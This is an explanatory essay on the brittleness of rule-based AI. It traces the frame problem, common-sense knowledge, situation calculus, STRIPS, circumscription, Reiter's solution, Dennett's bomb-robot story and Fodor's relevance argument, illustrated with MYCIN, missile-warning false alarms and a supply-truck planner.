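# The frame problem, common-sense knowledge and the brittleness of rule-based autonomy

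## What is brittleness, and what is supposed to cause it?

In computing, brittleness is the tendency of a program to fail sharply, and often without warning, in situations its designers didn't anticipate. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were using the word by the early 1980s, mostly about programs that ran on hand-written rules. A long-standing explanation is that brittleness comes from two old difficulties in the field. One is the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged and, more broadly, how to tell which facts matter. The other is common-sense knowledge, the mass of everyday facts that people rely on and never write down. Critics of military automation made a related argument in the 1980s about the computers that watch for nuclear attack, and people who work on air-defence missiles now routinely use the word "brittle".

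### Programs that people write and programs that learn

A rule-based system is a program whose conditions and responses were written by hand. A simple example is a traffic light that turns green when a detector under the road senses metal. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) noted that cyclists often have trouble at such lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector.

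An expert system is a rule-based system that encodes a specialist's knowledge, usually as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how its rules work. Each rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with its database of facts. If they match, it fills in the pattern's variables with specific items from the database, such as a named bacterium, and carries out the action. Otherwise, it tries another rule. MYCIN produces all its questions and recommendations by repeating this process.

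A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described situation to a goal. Given a cup in a closed cupboard and the goal of a filled cup on the table, a household planner might produce "open the cupboard, grasp the cup, put it on the table, pour the tea". The planner works out this sequence from descriptions, written by people, of what each action requires and brings about, so a gap in those descriptions becomes a gap in the plan. As McCarthy explained in the *Common Sense Knowledge* section of the lecture, MYCIN's rules instead go straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, with no prediction of what the treatment will do.

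A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to help apply the EU's AI Act, give the example of a spam filter. People label a collection of e-mails as spam or not spam, a training procedure finds patterns in the labelled examples, and the filter then sorts unlabelled messages. A rule-based filter would instead consist of instructions written by people, such as a list of suspicious words.

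The guidelines draw the legal boundary of "AI" elsewhere. They include early medical expert systems, because these draw inferences from encoded knowledge, but exclude software that only executes fixed rules written by humans. This distinction matters for regulation but very little for brittleness, since the designers of both kinds of system had to anticipate the situations it would face.

### What people mean by "brittle"

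McCarthy's lecture contains the classic definition of brittleness. McCarthy said that expert systems often perform impressively in their own domains but are brittle because they lack everyday knowledge and abilities. By brittle, he meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations.

Difficulty of extension and failure to detect limits are separate problems. The first affects the engineers, who must rework much of the program to cover one more kind of case. The second affects the user, who gets an answer that looks as confident as any other even when the program cannot handle the question. MYCIN, for example, recommended two weeks of an antibiotic for a cholera patient who would probably die long before the course ended. A program could have either defect without the other. If it stopped and reported an unfamiliar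 case, it would still be limited, and perhaps hard to improve, but it would not be dangerous in the same way.

In *CYC*, the plan for a huge database of everyday knowledge, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used "brittleness" for what happens when software encounters problems "not foreseen by its builders". This sense is closest to the definition at the head of this section, and it applies to any software, not only expert systems.

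The military usage is a little different. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley drew on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. He uses "brittle" to mean that the machine cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations. Its algorithms work in black and white, which leaves the grey cases to the human operators, if they have the time and expertise.

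"Ambiguous" fits the other definitions less well than "unusual" does. The designers of an air-defence system may have foreseen that a friendly aircraft can produce the same radar track as a hostile missile, but have no measurement that distinguishes the two. The problem is then in the sensor data, and would remain however much knowledge the programmers had written down. Or the information needed to tell them apart may exist outside the radar picture, such as in a flight schedule or the state of the battle, but the rules don't use it. Only this second case looks like a failure of anticipation or of knowledge. Accounts of military accidents seldom distinguish between the two cases.

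### Bugs, broken chips and incomplete specifications

Brittleness is one of many reasons programs fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that dependability engineers use. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A system can fail because it does not comply with its specification, the document that describes what it should do. It can also comply and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe the job.

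An ordinary bug is a departure from the specification, whereas brittleness is a problem of inadequate specification. Henry Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* illustrates the difference with a billing program that has to subtract the units a customer has already paid for from the total used, and send a bill for the remainder. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, the bills are wrong, and anyone with the specification can prove it. If the program is right but a customer has used nothing since the last bill, the customer receives a demand for £0.00. The program meets its specification, but whoever wrote it did not think of customers who owed nothing.

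Missile warning shows the same contrast, with higher stakes. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at the US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, although the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the cause was a faulty integrated circuit in a communications device at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD continually sent out test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the failing circuit replaced some of those zeros with 2s at random. The fault was in hardware used after the analysis was complete, so better rules for recognising a missile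 would have made no difference.

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Nothing had broken, but the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth. Smith wrote that the designers had not predicted this.

Smith argued that a mathematical proof that the warning software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers first make a model of the world, which keeps some details and drops others, and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness can show that the program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world. If the model leaves out the moon, a program proved correct will still not account for it. According to Smith, no theory existed of how models fit the world.

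Thompson reached the same conclusion about expert systems and added that even correct software on reliable hardware would be inadequate for launching missiles on warning, because designers cannot list every relevant situation beforehand. A utility company can correct its billing rules after the first few complaints, but nobody gets that chance after a mistaken launch. A simulation will not reveal the missing situations if its builders work from the same incomplete list.

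The car industry has since written this distinction into its standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance of a function. A separate series of standards covers hazards caused by faults.

Some incidents are harder to classify. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass raid because somebody had inadvertently fed them data from a simulated attack. This was plausibly both an operator's mistake and a situation the designers should have anticipated. Nearly every accident involves some circumstance that somebody failed to foresee, so with enough hindsight they can all be attributed to brittleness. The term helps explain a failure only if someone could have determined beforehand which situations had been anticipated, for example from the specification or operating instructions.

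### The explanation, taken apart

The traditional explanation of brittleness uses three ideas. The logical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. For example, a program given only the rule that moving a box changes its position cannot deduce that the box keeps its colour. According to *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have more or less solved this logical problem. Philosophers drew from it the wider relevance problem, which is how a reasoner picks out the facts that matter without examining all of them. Common-sense knowledge consists of everyday facts about objects, people and events that nearly everyone knows and hardly anyone writes down. Lenat and colleagues described it as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as that an object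 cannot be in two places at once.

The explanation for brittleness contains three claims, which people usually present as one. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next.

The *edge claim* is that hand-written rules work in the situations their programmers anticipated and fail just outside them. Evidence against it would include rule-based programs that kept working in unforeseen conditions, lost performance gradually, or stopped and reported the problem, as well as accident records in which most failures happened under ordinary, foreseen conditions. If learned systems fail just as badly at the edge of their training data, the edge claim is true but describes a weakness that isn't specific to rules. DARPA (2018), the Pentagon's research agency, called hand-crafted rule-based systems "fragile and limited", and in the same announcement complained that learned systems do not adapt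 to changing conditions. The agency was launching a $2 billion campaign to improve on both, so it had reason to dwell on their faults, and its verdict on learned systems predates today's language models.

The *cause claim*, that rules fail at the edge because of the frame problem and missing common sense, is much harder to test. Brittle failures in which something else was missing would count against it, and the Thule alarm may be one. The design didn't account for this particular radar picking up an echo from the rising moon, which is a matter of specialist engineering rather than common sense. A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that the people at the threat-assessment conference doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, and that a machine with common sense could have doubted it on the same grounds. A gap in technical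 knowledge produced the alarm, and everyday judgement about what attackers do stopped it going further. Whether the machine failed because it lacked technical knowledge or common sense depends on what one thinks its job was.

Some programs do well without common sense, which also bears on the claim that lacking it causes brittleness. In the discussion printed with the part of the lecture on *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy denied that the need for common sense was a truism, and pointed out that chess programs had none and that MYCIN's users were supposed to supply their own. So a lack of common sense does harm only where the task requires it and no person supplies it. A program that had a very large store of everyday knowledge but remained as brittle as before would be even stronger evidence against the claim.

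In its logical form, the frame problem can affect only programs that reason about the effects of actions. Traffic lights and MYCIN don't do this, so their brittleness must have another source. Any brittleness caused by the frame problem would be found in planners, which do reason about the effects of actions.

Common sense has the opposite weakness of seeming to apply to everything. In *What Is Common Sense?*, another part of the lecture, McCarthy conceded that researchers did not agree on what the capability was, and that even the distinction between common-sense knowledge and common-sense reasoning was not firm. With so loose a concept, a critic can blame any failure on a lack of common sense after the fact. For that diagnosis to count as evidence, the critic has to name the specific everyday fact the program lacked and show that having it would have changed the outcome.

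The *military claim* is that rule-based military machines share the defect, and for the same reasons. It is somewhat plausible even without evidence, because an enemy has every incentive to create situations the designers did not expect. Evidence against it would include inquiries that found the rules sound and the surrounding organisation at fault, military tasks narrow enough for designers to cover nearly every case, and alarming failures with a quite different cause, such as the chip failure of June 1980. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms brittle, but he also blames poor training and naive trust in the machine for the friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003.

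## Why is it hard to tell a machine what an action leaves unchanged?

A planner has to predict what will be true after each step of its plan. Each step leaves most facts unchanged, and people rely on this without noticing. A program that reasons in logic can rely on it only if somebody states what stays the same, and researchers spent more than twenty years looking for a compact way to state this.

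### Situations, fluents and actions

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out the situation calculus, a way of describing change in ordinary logic. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program holds some facts about a situation and deduces others. A fluent is a property of the world that can change over time, such as a vehicle's position. According to Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), McCarthy took the word from Isaac Newton.

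Actions lead from one situation to another. In the notation most textbooks now use, S₀ is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. If a truck takes on cargo and then drives to an outpost, the resulting situation is

do(drive(outpost), do(load, S₀)).

In this example, a supply truck carries stores from a depot, over a bridge, to an outpost. Its planner has five actions and tracks six fluents. The table shows which actions change which fluents.

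| Action | Position | Cargo aboard | Fuel | Radio link | Bridge intact | Escort present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | changes | same | same | same | same | same |
| Load | same | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Unload | same | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Refuel | same | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Transmit | same | same | same | changes | same | same |

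Five of the thirty cells are effects. Each one needs an effect axiom, which is a formula stating what the action changes:

- Fuel(s) → position(do(drive(y), s)) = y. If the truck has fuel, then after driving to y it is at y.
- Cargo(do(load, s)). After loading, there is cargo aboard.
- ¬Cargo(do(unload, s)). After unloading, there is not.
- Fuel(do(refuel, s)). After refuelling, the truck has fuel.
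- Link(do(transmit, s)). After transmitting, the radio link is up.

The table records only whether the truck has fuel and omits the fuel burned by driving. This simplification is tolerable for a truck that shuttles a few kilometres, but wrong for a long haul.

Now suppose the truck starts at the depot with cargo and fuel, and drives to the outpost. The five axioms don't settle whether the cargo is still aboard when it arrives. In logic, a conclusion follows from a set of axioms only if it holds in every imaginable world where the axioms are true. All five axioms are true in a world where cargo vanishes whenever a truck moves, because none of them mentions driving and cargo together. So the planner can't deduce whether the cargo is still aboard, and can't prove that its plan will deliver anything.

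McCarthy and Hayes encountered this problem when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their axioms did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the phone book, or that the other person was still at home. They added both facts by hand and called the additions "quite ad hoc".

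### Counting the things that don't happen

Adding such facts systematically means writing frame axioms. A frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular fluent alone, for example

Cargo(do(drive(y), s)) ↔ Cargo(s),

which means that there is cargo aboard after a drive exactly when there was cargo aboard before it. The truck needs one of these for every cell marked "same", so 25 frame axioms accompany the five effect axioms. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. Later textbooks often double the figure, because they use one axiom to keep a true fluent true and another to keep a false fluent false. By that count Schwering, in *Reasoning about Actions*, gets 20,000 frame axioms for 100 actions and 100 fluents.

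A planner for a supply network might have 100 actions and 1,000 fluents. If each action changes five fluents, there are 500 effects among 100,000 action-fluent pairs, which leaves 99,500 frame axioms, or 199,000 with the doubling. That is 199 frame axioms for every effect, compared with five for the truck. As a domain grows, nearly all the axioms its designers write state what actions leave unchanged.

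Part of the trouble with 199,000 short formulas is getting them right, since each one is a factual claim that somebody has to think about. Storing them is easy for a computer. *Actions*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), lists two requirements for a good solution. The person building the knowledge base should have to write only the effects of actions, and nothing should be left out by accident. Explicit frame axioms meet neither requirement. If the designers of the supply network decide to track the truck's tyres too, they have to consider that new fluent against all 100 actions.

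Reasoning with the axioms also takes time. To show that the cargo is aboard after a plan of twenty steps, the program may have to apply a frame axiom at every step, and do the same for any other fluent that the plan depends on. The lecture slides *Actions and Change* call this the inferential frame problem, as distinct from the representational frame problem of writing the axioms down.

### STRIPS: edit the list and leave the rest

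McCarthy and Hayes suggested a solution in the same paper. A designer could attach a group of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that all the others stay the same. They compared this to assignment in a programming language, where a programmer who sets one variable doesn't have to state that the others keep their values.

STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, put much the same idea into practice. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explained it as a response to an earlier system that used a theorem prover both to find a plan and to prove individual facts, all in one enormous search. That system also needed frame axioms, so after every move by the robot it might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the relations that an action affects and assumed that the rest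 remain valid.

A STRIPS action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For the truck, the action of driving from x to y looks like this:

- Precondition: the truck is at x, it has fuel, and the bridge is intact.
- Delete: the truck is at x.
- Add: the truck is at y.

The planner keeps a list of facts about the current state, such as "at the depot", "cargo aboard", "has fuel", "bridge intact" and "escort present". To predict what happens if the truck drives to the outpost, it checks that the preconditions are on the list, then replaces "at the depot" with "at the outpost". "Cargo aboard" remains true because the planner did not change it. This method needs no frame axioms, and the amount of work depends on how much changes, not on the length of the list. Philosophers call this the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Drew McDermott.

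In STRIPS, the procedure that updates the state keeps every fact that the action's description does not delete. Nilsson and Fikes deliberately took this step out of the logic and used theorem proving only to answer questions within a single state. The planner therefore has no statement that driving a vehicle leaves its cargo on board, so it cannot examine that assumption or make exceptions to it.

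Many later planners in the STRIPS style store only simple facts and add the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false. If nobody has entered "escort present" or "road mined", the planner proceeds as though there is no escort and the road is clear. The closed-world assumption fills gaps in the description of a single moment, whereas the persistence convention fills gaps between one moment and the next. Both work well in a warehouse where the staff log every box, but less well on a wartime road, where a missing entry usually means that nobody has looked.

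STRIPS also had trouble with facts that depend on other facts. Suppose a program works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores that conclusion. The conclusion becomes false as soon as the robot pushes one box away, but the delete list for pushing may remove only the old position and not mention "next to". Nilsson and Fikes responded by having the designers choose primitive relations, such as position, and tag every derived fact with the primitive facts it depends on. Before using a derived fact, the program checks that those primitive facts are still in its list of current facts. For the truck, "within range of the depot's radio mast" would need such a tag.

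This style of planning became dominant in practice. De Giacomo and Levesque suggest in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors* that many researchers abandoned the situation calculus for STRIPS because general theorem provers were so ineffective. The planning language PDDL descends from STRIPS, and the International Planning Competition uses extensions of PDDL.

### Assuming that things stay the same

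Logicians still wanted a program to deduce that things persist. The natural rule is that a fact stays true after an action unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule has an open-ended list of exceptions, so new information must be able to cancel its conclusions. Classical logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never cancel an old conclusion. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when new information contradicts it.

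McCarthy's version was circumscription. Its central axiom says that a fact f, true in situation s, is still true after event e unless f is abnormal with respect to e in s:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s)).

(RESULT(e, s) is the same as do(e, s), and T means "is true in".) The program then assumes that there are no more abnormalities than the axioms require. Of the possible worlds that fit the axioms, it keeps only the minimal ones. A world is minimal if no other world that fits the axioms has a proper subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it holds in all the minimal worlds. For the truck, this single axiom would replace all 25 frame axioms.

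In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) tried the method on a short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills. The axioms list no effects for waiting. People expect the person to be dead at the end.

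The expected outcome has one abnormality, which is that the person does not stay alive after the shot. But a second outcome is also minimal. In it, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and the person lives. The only abnormality here is that the gun does not stay loaded. Neither outcome's abnormalities include the other's, so the method cannot rule out either one, and it follows only that the person is dead or alive.

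The same difficulty can arise with the truck, which refuels, transmits a message and then drives to the outpost. In the expected outcome, the only abnormality is that "at the depot" stops being true when the truck drives. In the other, the only abnormality is that the fuel disappears during the transmission, so the truck never leaves. Because each outcome has one abnormality, a planner that used circumscription in this form could not conclude that the truck would arrive.

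Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem was not specific to circumscription, since two other nonmonotonic logics gave the same pair of outcomes. It arose because none of these logics used the order of events to choose between outcomes. People run the story forwards and assume at each step that nothing odd happens. The rival outcome comes from running it backwards, assuming first that the person survives the shot and then inferring that the gun must have been empty. Yoav Shoham obtained the outcome in which the person dies by proposing a logic that favours outcomes in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Vladimir Lifschitz obtained it by modifying circumscription so that a designer could state the same preference.

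Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed by these repairs. The appeal of circumscription had been that one general principle would pick out the sensible conclusions in any domain. With the repairs, someone had to know the sensible conclusions first and tailor the axiom to produce them. They also pointed out that the preference for late abnormalities is not always right. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded. How long a gun stays loaded or a tank stays full depends on facts about guns and tanks, which no general principle of logic can supply.

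### Reiter's solution

Reiter's *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991) presents a solution that needs only classical logic. It turns each fluent's effect axioms into one formula, called a successor-state axiom, which specifies exactly when the fluent is true after any action.

The first step is to collect the effects on cargo and rewrite them with a variable a that can stand for any action:

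a = load → Cargo(do(a, s))

a = unload → ¬Cargo(do(a, s)).

The second step is to assume that these are the only ways in which cargo can change. If there was no cargo before an action and there is some after it, the action must have been loading. If there was cargo before and there is none after, it must have been unloading:

¬Cargo(s) ∧ Cargo(do(a, s)) → a = load

Cargo(s) ∧ ¬Cargo(do(a, s)) → a = unload.

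Brachman and Levesque remark that formulas of this kind are frame axioms in a different form. The second can be rearranged into the rule that cargo already aboard stays aboard after any action except unloading. This one line covers driving, refuelling, transmitting and any other action the designers might add later.

The last step combines all four formulas:

Cargo(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Cargo(s) ∧ a ≠ unload).

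Cargo is aboard after an action exactly when the action was loading, or cargo was already aboard and the action was not unloading. The program also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different. Otherwise "drive" might be another name for "unload", and the program couldn't conclude that the cargo is still aboard after a drive.

The bridge is simpler still. None of the five actions affects it, so its successor-state axiom is

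Bridge(do(a, s)) ↔ Bridge(s).

To find out whether the truck has cargo aboard after it refuels, drives and transmits, the program works backwards. Transmitting is neither loading nor unloading, so the truck has cargo after the transmission if and only if it had cargo before. The same reasoning applies to the drive and then the refuelling, so the question becomes whether the truck had cargo in S₀, which the program can look up. In a lecture, Soutchanski calls this procedure regression.

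The truck now needs 11 axioms instead of up to 60 frame axioms by the doubled estimate: six successor-state axioms and five precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. The supply network needs 1,100 instead of up to 200,000. These counts exclude the axioms about names, whose number grows with the square of the number of actions, but a program can generate those. Each successor-state axiom stays short if few actions affect its fluent. An action such as "shell the depot" would slightly lengthen the axioms for most of the things at the depot, because it would appear in each of them.

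Reiter calls his approach "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's subtitle. According to Soutchanski, the "sometimes" means that the solution covers only actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no time, in a world without constraints that produce indirect effects. It does not cover a truck that drives while its crew transmits, or a transmission that gets through half the time. Researchers have since extended this and similar approaches to most such cases.

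### Preconditions and side effects

Two related difficulties were not solved so neatly. One of them, the qualification problem, is the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in their telephone example, where the page with the number might be missing, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the entry, or the phone system might be out of order. They gave seven such exceptions and observed that the list could be extended indefinitely. They thought AI would need some formalism for "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

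For the truck, a designer might write that driving to the outpost is possible only if the bridge is intact. This is true but not much use to a planner, because it never establishes that a drive is possible. To plan anything, the program needs the reverse statement, that if the bridge is intact then the truck can drive. That is false if the driver is ill, the battery is flat, there is ice on the hill or a military policeman has closed the road. Schwering separates the important qualifications, such as whether a bus goes to your destination, from minor ones, such as whether it has a driver and keys. Reiter's approach, as both Schwering and Soutchanski present it, is to list the important ones and ignore the rest. The precondition axiom for driving then becomes

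Poss(drive(y), s) ↔ Bridge(s),

which asserts that a broken bridge is the only thing that can ever stop the truck.

Default reasoning allows a more accurate rule, that the truck can normally drive if the bridge is intact. McCarthy and Hayes sketched an operator, "normally", for such rules. The program could then withdraw its conclusion on learning that the battery was flat, but only if some axiom connected flat batteries with trucks that don't start. The designer can leave batteries out of the rule about driving, but someone still has to write that axiom.

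The ramification problem is the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects. Say the outpost lies behind a ridge that blocks radio signals. The truck can never be at the outpost with its radio link up, so driving there cuts the link, although the table says that driving leaves the link alone. One of the 25 frame axioms was therefore false for this particular outpost. With the ridge taken into account, the successor-state axiom for the link is

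Link(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = transmit ∧ position(s) ≠ outpost) ∨ (Link(s) ∧ ¬(a = drive(outpost) ∧ Fuel(s))).

Adding one fact about the terrain changes the axiom in two places. Transmitting from the outpost no longer opens a link, and driving to the outpost breaks any open link if the truck has enough fuel to get there.

It would be more convenient to state the fact about the ridge once and let the program work out the consequences. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) shows how to do this for a restricted class of theories. The general case is harder because a constraint can imply an indirect effect or an extra precondition, and its logical form may not show which. For example, the truck can't be at the outpost with its link up, and it can't be in the depot's wash bay with cargo aboard, because the load is too tall for the roof. Both constraints have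 the form "never this position together with that fluent". If the truck drives to the outpost with its link up, the link drops. If it tries to enter the wash bay with cargo aboard, it can't get in, and the planner shouldn't infer that entering would unload it. A person sees this difference immediately because they already know how radios and roofs work.

### What "solved" means

The logical frame problem is solved in the sense that a designer who lists all the effects of all the actions doesn't have to list the non-effects too. The second step in Reiter's derivation makes this possible by assuming that the listed causes of change are the only ones. De Giacomo and Levesque call this a strong completeness assumption.

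Under the successor-state axiom for the bridge, the bridge is intact after an action if and only if it was intact before. If it was intact in the initial situation, S₀, it stays intact in every situation the theory can describe, whatever the truck does. Suppose the river rises and carries the bridge away. No action on the list affects bridges, so the theory still implies that the bridge is intact, and the planner sends the truck across. If a scout then reports that the bridge is gone, adding the report to the theory produces a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Somebody has to change an axiom before the report can be added consistently.

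The missing cause can also be something the truck itself does. If the truck's table omits the fuel that driving burns, Reiter's method yields an axiom by which a truck that starts with fuel still has it after a thousand trips. A designer writing frame axioms by hand would have had to type "driving leaves the fuel unchanged", and might have stopped to reconsider. Reiter's method derives the same falsehood from the omission, so the designer never sees that sentence. But the mistake is much easier to fix, because the designer only has to correct the axiom for fuel.

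The assumption that solves the frame problem explains a planner's brittleness much better than the problem itself does. A planner with no solution couldn't conclude that its cargo was still aboard, and its designers would notice on the first day. A brittle program has nearly the opposite fault, because it reaches a definite conclusion when it shouldn't. The solutions to the frame problem make this possible by treating the absence of a listed cause as proof that nothing changed. STRIPS does this with its add and delete lists, and Reiter does it with the completeness assumption.

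People also assume that bridges stay up, and they are usually right. One could therefore argue that the assumption is harmless if a machine can revise it. There are two standard ways to make such revision possible.

The first is to add exogenous events, which are changes that the machine doesn't cause. The designer puts a flood on the list of actions, as something that happens without the truck doing it:

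Bridge(do(a, s)) ↔ Bridge(s) ∧ a ≠ flood.

The theory can now describe a washed-out bridge, but it handles only floods. Enemy engineers, an overweight tank and slow decay would each need a separate entry. The program also has to find out that a flood has happened. If it assumes there has been no flood unless someone reports one, it repeats the original mistake whenever a flood goes unreported. If it allows for a flood between any two actions, it can never prove that the bridge will be there, and so can never prove that a plan to cross it will work. *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, a discussion note, gives "All the actions/events are explicitly known" as an example of an assumption about our knowledge of the world rather than the world itself. Another approach in classical logic extends to simple worlds where several agents act at once, but *Monotonic solution of the frame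 problem* acknowledges that the ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

The second repair is sensing. De Giacomo and Levesque attach a condition, called a guard, to each successor-state axiom, so that the axiom applies only when the guard is true. One of their examples is a robot in an office building. If the robot is alone, a door stays as the robot left it. If other people are around, the robot can conclude nothing from the door's earlier state, but when it stands in front of the door, its sensor shows whether the door is open. A robot on security duty could close a door, return later to find it open, and infer that it was not alone.

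The truck's designer could do the same for the bridge with two axioms: in dry weather the bridge stays as it was, and when the truck is at the river, the bridge is intact exactly when the camera detects a roadway. When the truck is at the depot in wet weather, the planner would then correctly draw no conclusion about the bridge. This is a real improvement, because the program can now leave the bridge's condition undetermined. The planner could send the truck to the river to look, and a machine can also use this kind of sensing to check a plan while carrying it out.

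De Giacomo and Levesque acknowledge that their method can't answer every question, because sometimes even the actions and sensor readings together don't contain enough information. They suggest that in practice one might ask the robot about a fluent only when its history of actions and readings is enough to answer the question. For the truck, that means asking about the bridge in wet weather only once the camera has captured the bridge.

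The guards and sensor axioms are also hand-written and can be as incomplete as the axioms they repair. The dry-weather guard doesn't rule out sabotage, which can happen in any weather. The camera axiom assumes a clean lens and enough light. Above all, the designer must have foreseen that the state of the bridge could matter and included it among the six fluents. If the flood spares the bridge but washes out the road beyond it, the planner has no fluent for the road, no guard that fails and no sensor reading to interpret. The relevance problem begins here, because the logic can track six fluents perfectly but gives the planner no way to discover that it needs a seventh.

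## Can a machine work out which facts matter?

The truck's designers can add a seventh fluent for the road beyond the river once somebody tells them that the road matters, but a machine working alone would have to notice this itself, ideally before it sets off. This is the relevance problem, which philosophers took up in the late 1970s and 1980s as a wider version of the frame problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett called it "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had missed.

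Dennett thought philosophers had missed the problem because people cope with it so easily. To make a turkey sandwich and pour a beer at midnight, you have to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread with the knife. People use such facts without noticing, but a computer starts without them. Its programmers have to supply the facts and also solve the relevance problem, which is getting the computer to retrieve the right few in time to use them.

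### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will have the side effect of bringing the bomb along.

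The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. It is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon when the bomb explodes. Any action has endless consequences like these, and nearly all of them are useless.

The third robot, R2D1, can label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again. R2D1 has to derive and inspect each consequence before ignoring it, so the labels only add work. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on the technical reason, which is that new axioms never cancel old conclusions in classical logic. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted conclusions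 in place and add statements that they are irrelevant.

Better knowledge of the world would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make a noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to pick out the probability about the bomb from all the others before time runs out.

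The story is a weaker objection to real planners than it looks. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, called the design of Dennett's robot absurd, and few engineers would build a machine that lists what it is ignoring. A planner can instead work backwards from its goal. If the goal is an undamaged battery, the planner searches for what could damage it and finds the bomb. It then works out that the bomb will travel with the wagon, without ever considering the colour of the walls.

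This only works if someone has written an axiom that things on a wagon move with it, and has stated the goal properly. R1's goal was to get the battery out of the room, and its plan achieved that. In practice, brittle programs are much more like R1 than R2D1. They act promptly but overlook something. They don't keep thinking until the bomb goes off, because their designers have already decided which facts to consider.

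### Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the trouble went beyond bad robot design. His argument starts from a contrast between seeing and thinking. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads appear to have different lengths, even to someone who knows they are equal. Fodor concluded that the visual system is "encapsulated", meaning that it works from its own limited store of information and can't draw on everything the person knows. Thinking is not encapsulated, since a person solving a problem may use knowledge from anywhere.

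Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, reconstruct the rest of the argument from Fodor's books. With Fodor's point about the cost of searching added, it goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding what to believe is like testing a hypothesis in science.
2. Evidence for a scientific hypothesis can come from any field. In Fodor's phrase, "our botany constrains our astronomy".
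3. How much support a hypothesis has also depends on how it fits with everything else one believes.
4. So nobody can fix in advance which beliefs are relevant to a decision.
5. A computer would then have to search all its beliefs for every decision, which would take far too long.
6. So the reasoning at the centre of the mind is probably not computation, at least of any kind that we understand.

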